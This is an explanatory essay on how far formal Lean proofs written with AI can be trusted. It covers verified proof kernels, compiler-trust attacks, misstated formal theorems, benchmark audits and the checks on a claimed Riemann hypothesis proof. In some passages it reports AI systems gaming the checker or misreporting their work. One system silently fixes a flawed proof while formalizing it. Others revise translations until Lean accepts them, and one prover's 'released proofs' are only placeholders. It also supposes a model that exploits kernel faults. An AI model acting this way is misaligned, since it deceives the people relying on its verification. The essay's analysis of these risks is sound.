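The consistency proof is about con-leche's Lean code, but a computer runs a compiled version of it. To reduce the risk of a compiler fault, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. Breitner then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm.

Comparing con-leche with con-ron is a poor test of their logic because they share an algorithm, so any fault in it would affect both. In the Arena, they decline the same nine tests. A disagreement between them would suggest a compiler bug, a fault in the underlying software, or a translation mistake that the Aeneas proof had missed.

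Lean4lean's verification would provide more independent evidence. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the work had already found and fixed one soundness bug. The project also aims to prove the main facts about Lean's logic as a whole. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, the abstract of a January 2026 talk at POPL, notes that nobody had yet formalized the argument that Lean's rules are sound. In October de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. On December 3 Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

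A finished proof of lean4lean's correctness would also be evidence about the official kernel, because lean4lean follows the official C++ code closely. Con-leche's proof is not such evidence, because con-leche works differently, but it already helps check changes to Lean's rules. As Lean's developers simplify the rules that every kernel has to implement, Breitner makes each change in con-leche and repairs its proof. If a change made the rules unsound, the repair should fail.

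### Is the argument circular?

Lean's kernel had soundness bugs, so people wanted a verified checker. An AI system then wrote one, and the evidence for its soundness is a proof that the same kernel accepted.

As with any formal proof, the author's reliability doesn't matter, and a reader needs to examine only the theorem, the definitions it uses and the assumption about set theory. The kernel's record is a better reason for doubt. Suppose that someone has a proof of a false theorem that exploits a fault in the official kernel. Con-leche would also have to accept it, and that could happen in four ways:

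- The set theory is inconsistent. Lean's logic would then be inconsistent as well, and a perfect checker would accept proofs of false theorems.
- The consistency theorem is true but covers too little. For example, it might leave out the code that reads the file. Somebody has to find this by reading the theorem.
- The consistency theorem is false, and its proof exploits a fault in the official kernel. Here the argument really would be circular.
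- The compiled program behaves differently from the Lean code that the theorem describes.

The circular case requires the official kernel to fail twice, once on the false theorem and once on con-leche's proof. An accidental mistake in the consistency proof would hardly ever trigger a kernel fault. A model that had learned to exploit the kernel might trigger one, but other checkers can examine the same proof. The Lean Kernel Arena includes a 669-megabyte test named "con-leche", presumably an export of the program with its consistency proof, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept it, including nanoda and lean4lean. Seven decline it or run out of time. The other two reject it, but they also reject Lean's basic library, so their rejections are weak evidence of a flaw in the proof.

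Con-leche also accepts the test, but this adds almost no support, because a faulty checker might well accept a faulty proof of its own soundness. The support comes from programs that other people wrote without using con-leche's proof.

### Faults below the source code

Ken Thompson described the classic attack on compiled programs in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He made two changes to a C compiler. The first added a secret password to the Unix login program whenever the compiler compiled it. The second inserted both changes into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiled its own source code. Thompson could then delete both changes from the source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the compromised compiler would still produce a compromised compiler.

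Lean is in principle open to the same attack, because its compiler has been written in Lean since 2025 and compiles itself. A tampered compiler could make con-leche accept a particular bad file, even though the consistency proof would still be valid.

David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling, which he set out in full in a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler for the same language:

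1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result will usually differ from the suspect program byte for byte, because the two compilers generate different machine code, but it should behave the same way.
2. Use that result to compile the suspect compiler's source again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect program. If the suspect program really came from compiling its own source, and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the two files should be identical.

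The second compiler only has to be free of the same hidden trick, not trustworthy in general. A match shows that the program corresponds to its source, but the procedure would not catch an ordinary bug in that source.

Con-ron runs the same algorithm through Rust's compiler instead of testing Lean's. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the two compilers, or the two languages' runtime systems, contain the same bug. That seems right for most of the code involved. But Lean's compiler produces C, which it normally passes to the Clang compiler, and both Clang and the standard Rust compiler use LLVM to generate machine code, so a fault in LLVM could affect both checkers. The Arena also lists con-agua, which is written in assembly language and needs no compiler. Its name and its identical verdicts suggest that it is another relative of con-leche.

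Recent faults have been accidental bugs in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports one that the security company Trail of Bits found with GPT-5.6, in a function that extracts part of a string. For one byte at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Combining the two results let Ilunga prove that the empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that, Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

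Lean displayed its usual check marks beside this "proof", but the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code. The bug was not in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

The same kind of fault is more worrying in a verified checker written in Lean. Con-leche's correctness proof uses the logical definition of every function, but the running program uses compiled code. If an attacker could get con-leche to call a function whose compiled code differs from its definition, with an extreme input at the right moment, the program might accept a file that the verified algorithm rejects. No axiom list would reveal this, because the fault would be in the checker and not in the proof being checked. The memory-counter overflow found in August was also in Lean's runtime, which the official kernel and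 con-leche share.

Another Lean program shows a similar division between proved code and what lies beneath it. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a report on a program that its developers had proved correct. With Claude's help, a tester then ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application's own code. The tester did find two bugs outside the proofs. One came from a requirement that nobody had specified, and the other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime.

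### A bound that doesn't assume independence

Con-leche may have no faults, and this possibility makes the effect of adding it to a panel easier to calculate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied safety systems in which either of two programs can bring the system to a safe state. Program A is ordinary software with a known failure rate, and program B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it is "possibly perfect". Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation.

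In proof checking, the safe state is rejection, and a failure is the acceptance of a wrong proof. Let *a* be the chance that A accepts a randomly chosen wrong proof, and let *n* be the probability that B is not perfect. If B is perfect, the two can't both fail. If it isn't, they can't both fail more often than A fails alone. Therefore:

chance that both checkers fail ≤ *a* × *n*

Suppose A accepts one in 10,000 wrong proofs and B has a 5% chance of having a fault that could make it accept a wrong proof. The chance that both accept a given wrong proof is then at most one in 200,000.

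Two ordinary checkers that each accept one wrong proof in 10,000 would both accept one in 100 million if they failed independently. But if they tended to fail on the same proofs, the figure could be as high as one in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby's bound allows for the worst overlap, in which an imperfect B misses everything that A misses. It assumes only that A's failure rate is the same whether or not B is perfect. This is much easier to accept than independent failures, because a difficult proof may make both checkers more likely to fail if they are imperfect, but whether B is perfect is settled when people build it.

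The difference grows when a search submits many wrong proofs. The table uses the same figures and assumes A's errors on different attempts are independent.

| Wrong proofs submitted | Chance that at least one passes A alone | Passes two ordinary checkers that fail independently | Passes A and a possibly perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.000001% | at most 0.0005% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | at most 3.2% |
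| 1 million | nearly 100% | 1% | at most 5% |
| 1 billion | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | at most 5% |

With enough attempts, a wrong proof will get past any pair of ordinary checkers whose errors are independent. The limit in the last column is 5% because no number of attempts can get a wrong proof past a perfect checker.

Using the bound also requires knowing *a* and *n*, which people have to estimate in practice. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* points out that a person's beliefs about the two numbers will not be independent. Suppose it is equally likely that *a* is one in 1,000 and *n* is 10%, or that *a* is one in 100,000 and *n* is 1%. Multiplying the averages gives a bound of about one in 36,000, but the correct average of the two products is about one in 20,000. For Lean's checkers, an inconsistency in the logic would be one reason for both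 numbers to be worse than expected.

Against a deliberate attack, *a* may not lower the bound at all, because someone who already has a way to fool the official kernel can make it fail every time. The bound then rises to *n*, the whole 5%. That figure is at most the sum of the chances of the four failures listed earlier. For instance, it could be made up of 0.1% for an inconsistent set theory, 1.5% for a theorem that covers too little, 0.4% for a faulty proof of the theorem and 3% for a compiled program that departs from its source. Running con-ron as well would reduce the 3% but have very little effect on the other 2%.

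## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

Running con-leche, con-ron and 34 other kernels on a proof checks it against the same formal statement 36 times. If that statement doesn't match the intended claim, all 36 kernels can be right and the claim is still unproved. Comparator can't solve this problem, because it compares the proof's statement with one that somebody wrote beforehand.

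Kevin Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem is fairly harmless because it is false. Other mistakes in the same line would be more harmful. The table shows the version from Xena, a corrected version, and two with different mistakes.

| Lean statement | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | Buzzard's version, which allows zeros | False, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ |
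| `∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | Fermat's Last Theorem | True and very hard to prove |
| `∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∃ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | For each *n*, some numbers fail to solve the equation | True and trivial, because 1 + 1 ≠ 1 |
| `∀ a b c n : ℕ, a < 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | A claim about natural numbers below zero | True and trivial, because there are none |

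The last two have very short proofs, and every correct kernel will accept them.

Mistakes like these are more common among proved statements than among statements in general. Suppose people formalize 100 open problems and get 90 right. Of the ten mistakes, five make the statement false and five make it trivial. An AI system then proves nine of the 90 correct statements and all five trivial ones. Lean accepts all 14 proofs, but five of them (36%) are of the wrong statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) mentions a real case in which the AI system Aristotle solved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

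### How much there is to read

Buzzard writes that a Lean expert can usually tell easily whether a formal statement matches the one in a paper. This is true when Mathlib already has the definitions. In October 2026, for example, an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says this leaves little room for rigging.

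The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, is much harder to state. In November, Buzzard reported that a proposed Lean version of the statement alone, with no proof, relied on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which lacked some of the necessary definitions.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it, and the file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. A reader can skip most of them, but the statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines, including definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. If each 100 lines had even a 0.5% chance of containing a mistake that changes the theorem,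 the 5,600 lines would have a 24% chance of containing at least one.

### What OpenAI released in October

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, many with Lean code. Published counts of the formalized papers differ. On October 8, the French article *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) counted 162 verified manuscripts. Two days later, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% had a complete Lean proof, which would be 156 of the 372 problems or 303 of the 722 papers. In mid-November, Buzzard gave a figure of roughly 45% of the papers and a more specific one of 290 theorems.

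The counts differ partly because the number was growing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised to add formalizations as the company obtained them. People were also counting different things, since "some Lean code" can mean less than a complete proof. The best figure is Buzzard's 290, because it is the most recent and he also reports how many don't match their papers. In about 38 of the 290, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 with a formal version of the main result, or 35% of the 722 papers.

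OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. For one paper in eight, the attached Lean code did not confirm the main theorem.

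The other 252 may not all match their papers either. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the written and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". In November, Buzzard said that nobody had yet tested the release systematically, though he had no reason to expect the tests to fail.

OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the formalized papers are more reliable. If Lean code made no difference, there would still be a 21% chance that all three were among the 432 papers without it. The better reason to trust a formalized theorem is that the kernel would normally reject a Lean proof with a sign error.

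### Two audits of formal statements

AI provers are usually tested on benchmarks, which are collections of problems that people or AI systems have translated into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used ones (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench). The audit included the different versions in circulation, for a total of 13 collections and 10,318 problems.

Their programs looked for places where Lean's conventions differ from ordinary mathematics. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative real number. When a statement divided by *b*, the program tried to prove from the statement's assumptions that *b* isn't zero, and flagged the division if it failed. Other programs searched for counterexamples and for assumptions that contradict each other.

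The audit produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically confirmed as faults, for example by a counterexample. Neither figure is the number of wrong problems, because the same problem can appear in several collections and one statement can set off several warnings. Half of the 398 were unproved axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Many of the other findings were false alarms or harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 were real.

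An olympiad problem from CombiBench shows how a small mistake can invalidate a formal statement. The problem concerns an infinite word in the letters *a* and *b* that repeats with smallest period *N*. The Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below *N* be a period. But zero is below *N*, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period of every word. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, and anything follows from them. A prover could "solve" the problem in a few lines without using any property of the word.

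Faulty statements can also make provers look worse than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with confirmed faults that two provers had failed to solve. One prover then solved three of them, and the other solved two. Weak statements make provers look better than they are, and repairing those in ProofNet lowered the provers' scores.

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu rechecked all 635 proofs released for miniF2F by two systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. Every proof passed the kernel check without a `sorry`, though 11 of Kimina's relied on compiled code and so failed under the strictest rules. They then used a language model to score how closely the formal statements matched the original problems. In DeepSeek's part of the test set, 15.2% of the statements didn't match, even though their proofs had all passed the kernel check. This kind of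 automatic score is crude, but the rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the one human experts found in an earlier study.

They also found that the "released proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were just the benchmark's problems with `sorry` in place of each proof.

The rate can be much worse when an AI system chooses the statement as well as the proof. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that a system had proved in Lean while checking mathematical reasoning written in ordinary language. An automatic test rated 73.6% of them as correct and non-trivial, but a manual audit suggested that only about 43% captured the problem. For a problem whose answer was 129, one statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. One person audited 45 examples, so the 43% is a rough estimate.

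### Can any program translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the difficulty is fundamental. Their example is a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a given polynomial equation *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. The textbook then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an *n* exists. If *p* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, no such *n* exists, because *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is always a solution.

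Lean would still accept a careless translation. Mathlib's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. So *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and the kernel accepts a proof about a number that the textbook does not define.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that, once *k* is at least nine, no program can determine for every polynomial whether *n* exists, so a translator cannot always check this first. Any computer program can be turned into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input *n*. Deciding whether some *n* leaves the equation without a solution is therefore the same as deciding whether the program runs forever on at least one input. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program stops on a given input, and even a machine that could solve it would sometimes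 fail at this harder task.

Definitions with longer alternations of "for every" and "there is" lead to still harder questions, without limit, so faithful translation lies above every finite level of a standard ranking of unsolvable problems. Bastounis and colleagues mean this when they call it "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem rules out only a translator that gives a verdict on every such text and is never wrong, which is less than this phrase suggests. A more cautious translator could write the definition so that Lean requires a proof that *n* exists. It would get stuck on some texts that make sense, but it would never pass one that doesn't. The same limit applies to human readers, unless people can solve problems that no program can, yet mathematicians mostly understand one another's definitions.

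Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator must sometimes decline to translate. Their criticism of current practice is more damaging than the theorem. AI systems typically revise a translation until Lean accepts it, and a convenient default value passes that test just as well as a faithful definition.

### A true theorem with an unchecked argument

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factorization without saying so, and Lean confirmed the theorem without exposing the error in the written proof.

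Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different method. They claim only that the written proof hasn't been verified in Lean, not that it is wrong.

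They also grant that the Lean code shows that the theorem itself is correct. Avigad and colleagues likewise have little doubt about the result, although they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The formal theorem is enough for a reader who wants to know whether solutions can blow up, since the missing derivative doesn't affect that question. But a reader who wants to use the paper's sharper estimate in other work has no formal proof of it.

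A correct formal proof is some evidence that the written proof is sound, so Bastounis and colleagues go too far when they say it is no evidence at all. It shows that the written proof's conclusion is true, and unsound arguments reach true conclusions less often than sound ones. Suppose half of the written proofs are sound, and the unsound ones reach a true conclusion 60% of the time. Learning that the conclusion is true then raises the chance that the written proof is sound from 50% to about 63%, which is nowhere near enough to rely on one of its lemmas.

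Sometimes the written argument itself can be formalized. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes PISTIS, a system that splits a written proof into segments and translates each one into Lean. If the argument has a gap, a faithful translation shows where it is instead of bypassing it. So far PISTIS has worked on proofs in Euclidean geometry, which are very different from those in a paper on fluid equations.

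### How to test a formal statement

The simplest precaution is to use definitions that many people have already read and used. Human experts check Mathlib's definitions carefully, so when a statement is built from them, a reader has only a few new lines to examine. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a mistake in a shared library spreads to everything built on it, but heavy use makes such mistakes easier to find.

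Someone still has to read the new lines. *M2F* (2026) describes a system that translates whole textbooks into Lean. For the textbooks used in one part of its evaluation, a human expert compared every target theorem with the original text, and none of the statements needed changes. *M2F* treats this human audit as the only guarantee of faithfulness, because AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the AI system that wrote the statements.

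Definitions can also be tested by proving simple facts about them. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so it should be possible to prove this from a formal definition of the group. For a theorem, one can try small values, which immediately reveals the error in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. One can also look for an example that satisfies all the assumptions. The CombiBench problem would have failed this test, because no word satisfied its assumptions.

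Two people could also write the statement separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. But any two theorems are logically equivalent, because each can be proved without using the other. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" is equivalent in this sense to "there are infinitely many primes". *SemantEq* (2026) therefore audits the proof of equivalence. The proof must use one statement to derive the other in every branch of the argument, and it may use only a limited set of other steps. This catches a mistake made by one person, but not one that both make, such as forgetting that zero is a natural number.

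Buzzard writes that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification of finite simple groups correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list. The statement "every finite simple group is on the list" would then be false, and no sound kernel would accept a proof of it.

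A successful proof is good evidence against mistakes that make the formal statement false, but no evidence against mistakes that make it too weak. Defining the groups on the list so loosely that others also qualified would make the theorem easier to prove, as would defining "simple" so narrowly that some simple groups were left out. The difficulty of the proof is more informative about mistakes of this kind. A three-line proof of a famous conjecture should make people reread the statement, as happened with Erdős problem 124.

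### AI verifiers as readers of formal statements

There are too many formal statements for experts to check them all, so developers also use AI verifiers. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that uses ordinary software to determine whether a Lean theorem has a complete proof, and a separate language model step to judge whether the theorem matches the claim in the paper it formalizes.

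Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how well models do the second part. They collected 92 problems, many with known translation errors, and asked the models about six types of error in each. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 with reasoning found 91%, and 24% of the errors it reported were real.

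Some errors were much harder to find than others. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, Sonnet scored 0.57 for wrong definitions and 0.51 for missing or incorrect assumptions. It scored only 0.18 when the assumptions were clear but the Lean code expressed the problem wrongly. Newer models are probably better, though nobody seems to have published a comparable test of them.

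These results are good enough for a first screening but not for a final verdict. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read the output. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one of these without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the part on algebraic geometry, the system had proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

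### Adding the two risks

An accepted formal proof can fail to establish a claim because the statement is wrong or because the checkers made a mistake. Let *s* be the chance that the statement of an accepted proof is wrong, and *c* the chance that the checkers accepted an invalid proof. Then:

chance that the claim is unproved ≤ *s* + *c*

This holds whether or not the two failures are independent. If they are independent and both chances are small, the total is very close to their sum. The figures in the table are only illustrative.

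| Precautions | Statement risk | Checker risk | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, one kernel | 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| One reader, several kernels | 5% | 0.001% | 5.001% |
| Two readers, one kernel | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Two readers, several kernels | 1% | 0.001% | 1.001% |

Making the checkers 100 times more reliable hardly changes the total risk, while a second reader who catches four out of five remaining misstatements cuts it by almost 80%. For most AI-written formal proofs, an hour spent checking the statement therefore reduces risk more than adding another kernel. Adding a kernel can help more when the statement is only a few lines long, uses only Mathlib's definitions and has had hundreds of expert readers, because the risk of a misstatement may then be lower than the risk from a single kernel.

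## The Riemann hypothesis proof: what each layer of checking established

On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A version in ordinary prose had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to post it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

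Nobody could judge this proof by reading it, because the note describes the mathematics only in fragments. An expert quoted in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, saw the Lean code as the only reason to take the claim seriously. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in this one the next day.

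They based this on four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier for judging AI-written Lean code. Torres summarizes them as whether the Lean statement means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether the proof exploits a kernel bug.

### What the formal statement says

Alpöge used a formal statement that was already in Mathlib. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it. The statement is about the zeta function. For a complex number *s* whose real part is above 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and a standard method extends it to every other complex number except 1. The Lean code makes its claim in five parts:

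| Lean code | What it means |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is zero at *s*, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and *s* is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½. |

Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6, … trivial because they are easy to find. The positions of the other zeros determine how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

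Two details could have made the Lean statement wrong. Lean evaluates 1/2 as 0 for natural numbers, but the real part of *s* is a real number, so 1/2 is an ordinary half. The zeta function has no value at 1, where the sum grows without limit. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one, and the condition `s ≠ 1` keeps it from affecting the statement.

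A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. Mathlib contains proofs that this function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of *s* is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader can rely on these two theorems without studying the definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement, well before anyone had a proof. The project used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong.

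A further test came from Robin's inequality, which holds for a whole number *n* if the divisors of *n* add up to less than e^γ × *n* × ln(ln *n*), where γ is about 0.577. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that it holds for every *n* above 5,040 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's code with an existing formalization to obtain a Lean proof of the inequality for all such *n*. The proof is strong evidence that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis isn't too weak, because the inequality doesn't mention the zeta function. Even if Mathlib had defined that function wrongly, the proof and Robin's theorem would together establish the Riemann hypothesis.

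The archive's other four main theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. They include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for these functions, but not for the broader families of L-functions that the name often includes. The checks covered all five theorems, but the joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis.

### The checks and their results

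Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded the most detailed set of checks. The table combines Sutherland's page as it stood at 22:05 UTC on November 20 with Maier's account of the morning of November 22. The last two columns draw on The Lean Language Reference and the faults found in Lean's checkers during the summer. "Export" means the plain data file that comparator checks.

| Check | Result | Running time | What it rules out | Failures it shares with other rows |
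|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC | Missing files and unfinished steps | Faults in the official kernel; tampering by the archive's own code |
| Listing the axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms | Not given | Gaps marked `sorry`, added assumptions, reliance on compiled code | Tampering with Lean's internal records |
| Comparing library files | 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 others match the official copies | Not given | An altered copy of Mathlib | Mistakes in the genuine Mathlib |
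| Replay through the official kernel | All files accepted | Finished at about 18:17 UTC | Stored theorems that the kernel never examined | Faults in the official kernel; malformed compiled files |
| nanoda, on the export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | Faults found only in the official kernel | Rare cases that both programs' developers overlooked |
| con-leche, on the export | Newer version accepted; bundled version gave no verdict | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | Faults in the checking algorithm, if the set theory is consistent | Faults in Lean's compiler and runtime |
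| lean4lean, on the compiled files | All accepted, five of them on a second run | Finished at about 21:55 UTC | Slips in the official kernel's C++ code | Methods copied from the official kernel; Lean's compiler and runtime; malformed compiled files |
| con-ron, on the export | Accepted by November 22; bundled version gave no verdict | Not given | Compiler and runtime faults that affect only con-leche | con-leche's algorithm and the theorem about it |
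| Statement matching by con-leche | All five theorems match | Not given | Redefined terms and notation | A wrong definition in Mathlib |
| Statement matching by comparator | All five theorems match | Not given | Redefined terms and notation | A wrong definition in Mathlib |
| Official kernel and its "paranoid" variant, on the export | No verdict by November 22 | Many hours | Malformed compiled files | Faults in the official kernel |

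The first four rows all rely on Lean, and the archive's code could in theory have tampered with Lean while being compiled. Maier reports that a second build, in a sandbox without network access, produced an export identical to the first. This makes tampering during the first build very unlikely.

The joint statement overstated one result by listing Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier found that neither the official kernel nor its paranoid variant had produced a result by the next morning. Whoever wrote the statement may have been thinking of the replay, in which the official kernel accepted every proof, or may have known of someone else's run. The replay is slightly weaker evidence because it works from the compiled files instead of the export. Buzzard was still waiting for the full comparator run, and nobody seems to have published a final result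 for these long runs on the original proof.

The results marked "no verdict" are not evidence against the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't handle one of the proof's data types, so they stopped with a code that means neither acceptance nor rejection. A script that counted every result as either an acceptance or a rejection would have wrongly reported that two verified checkers had accepted the proof or that they had rejected it, depending on its default.

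The version of con-leche that accepted the proof was newer than the bundled one. Unlike most programs, con-leche relies on a consistency proof rather than testing for its safety, so the important question is whether the consistency proof covers the new version. Sutherland ran con-leche in the mode labelled "verified".

### What the second, third and fifth checkers added

Five separately maintained kernels accepted the original proof, in this order: the official one, nanoda, con-leche, lean4lean and con-ron. The first was practically enough to catch an honest mistake. The other four mattered in case the code exploited a fault in a kernel, perhaps without Alpöge knowing. Nobody would have noticed such an exploit by reading the 17 million lines of uncommented code.

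The proof used Lean 4.33.1, the release that fixed the last of the kernel faults found in August, so an exploit would have needed an unreported fault. According to Maier, some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual front-end checks. In ordinary use, such checks had kept the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" from causing harm, so a second kernel is more valuable when code bypasses them.

Suppose that among 100,000 claimed Lean proofs of famous conjectures, ten are correct, one is incorrect but passes by exploiting a fault in the official kernel, and the kernel rejects the rest. Passing the kernel's check then raises the chance that a proof is correct from 0.01% to 91%.

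The second checker, Nanoda, rejected three of the four bad proofs from the summer that could get past the official kernel even after export. If it has the same 75% chance of rejecting an exploit here, its acceptance raises the figure to 97.6%.

Con-leche was the third kernel to check the proof. The earlier illustration gave it a 5% chance of having a fault that could make it accept a wrong proof. Even if such a fault made it accept every wrong proof that the first two kernels had accepted, con-leche's acceptance would raise the figure to 99.9%.

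Lean4lean, the fourth checker, copies many of the official kernel's methods, but Lean's developers believe it lacks the one August fault that led both the official kernel and nanoda to accept an invalid proof. It would have been a useful backup if it had run third. It adds much less after con-leche, because both programs use Lean's compiler and runtime, the most likely sources of a remaining error.

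Con-ron, the fifth, runs con-leche's algorithm through a different compiler. If it removed the whole 3% risk given to con-leche's compiled program in the earlier illustration, the figure would rise from about 99.88% to 99.95%.

The starting numbers are invented, but the comparison between checkers doesn't depend on them. Nanoda cuts the number of surviving bad proofs to a quarter, con-leche to a twentieth or less, and con-ron to two fifths or more. Con-leche contributes most, even though it was third, because it may have no faults. None of the five reduces the risk that Mathlib's statement is wrong, but that risk was already small here because the statement is one line long and experts had vetted it.

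### Does it matter that Claude ran the checks?

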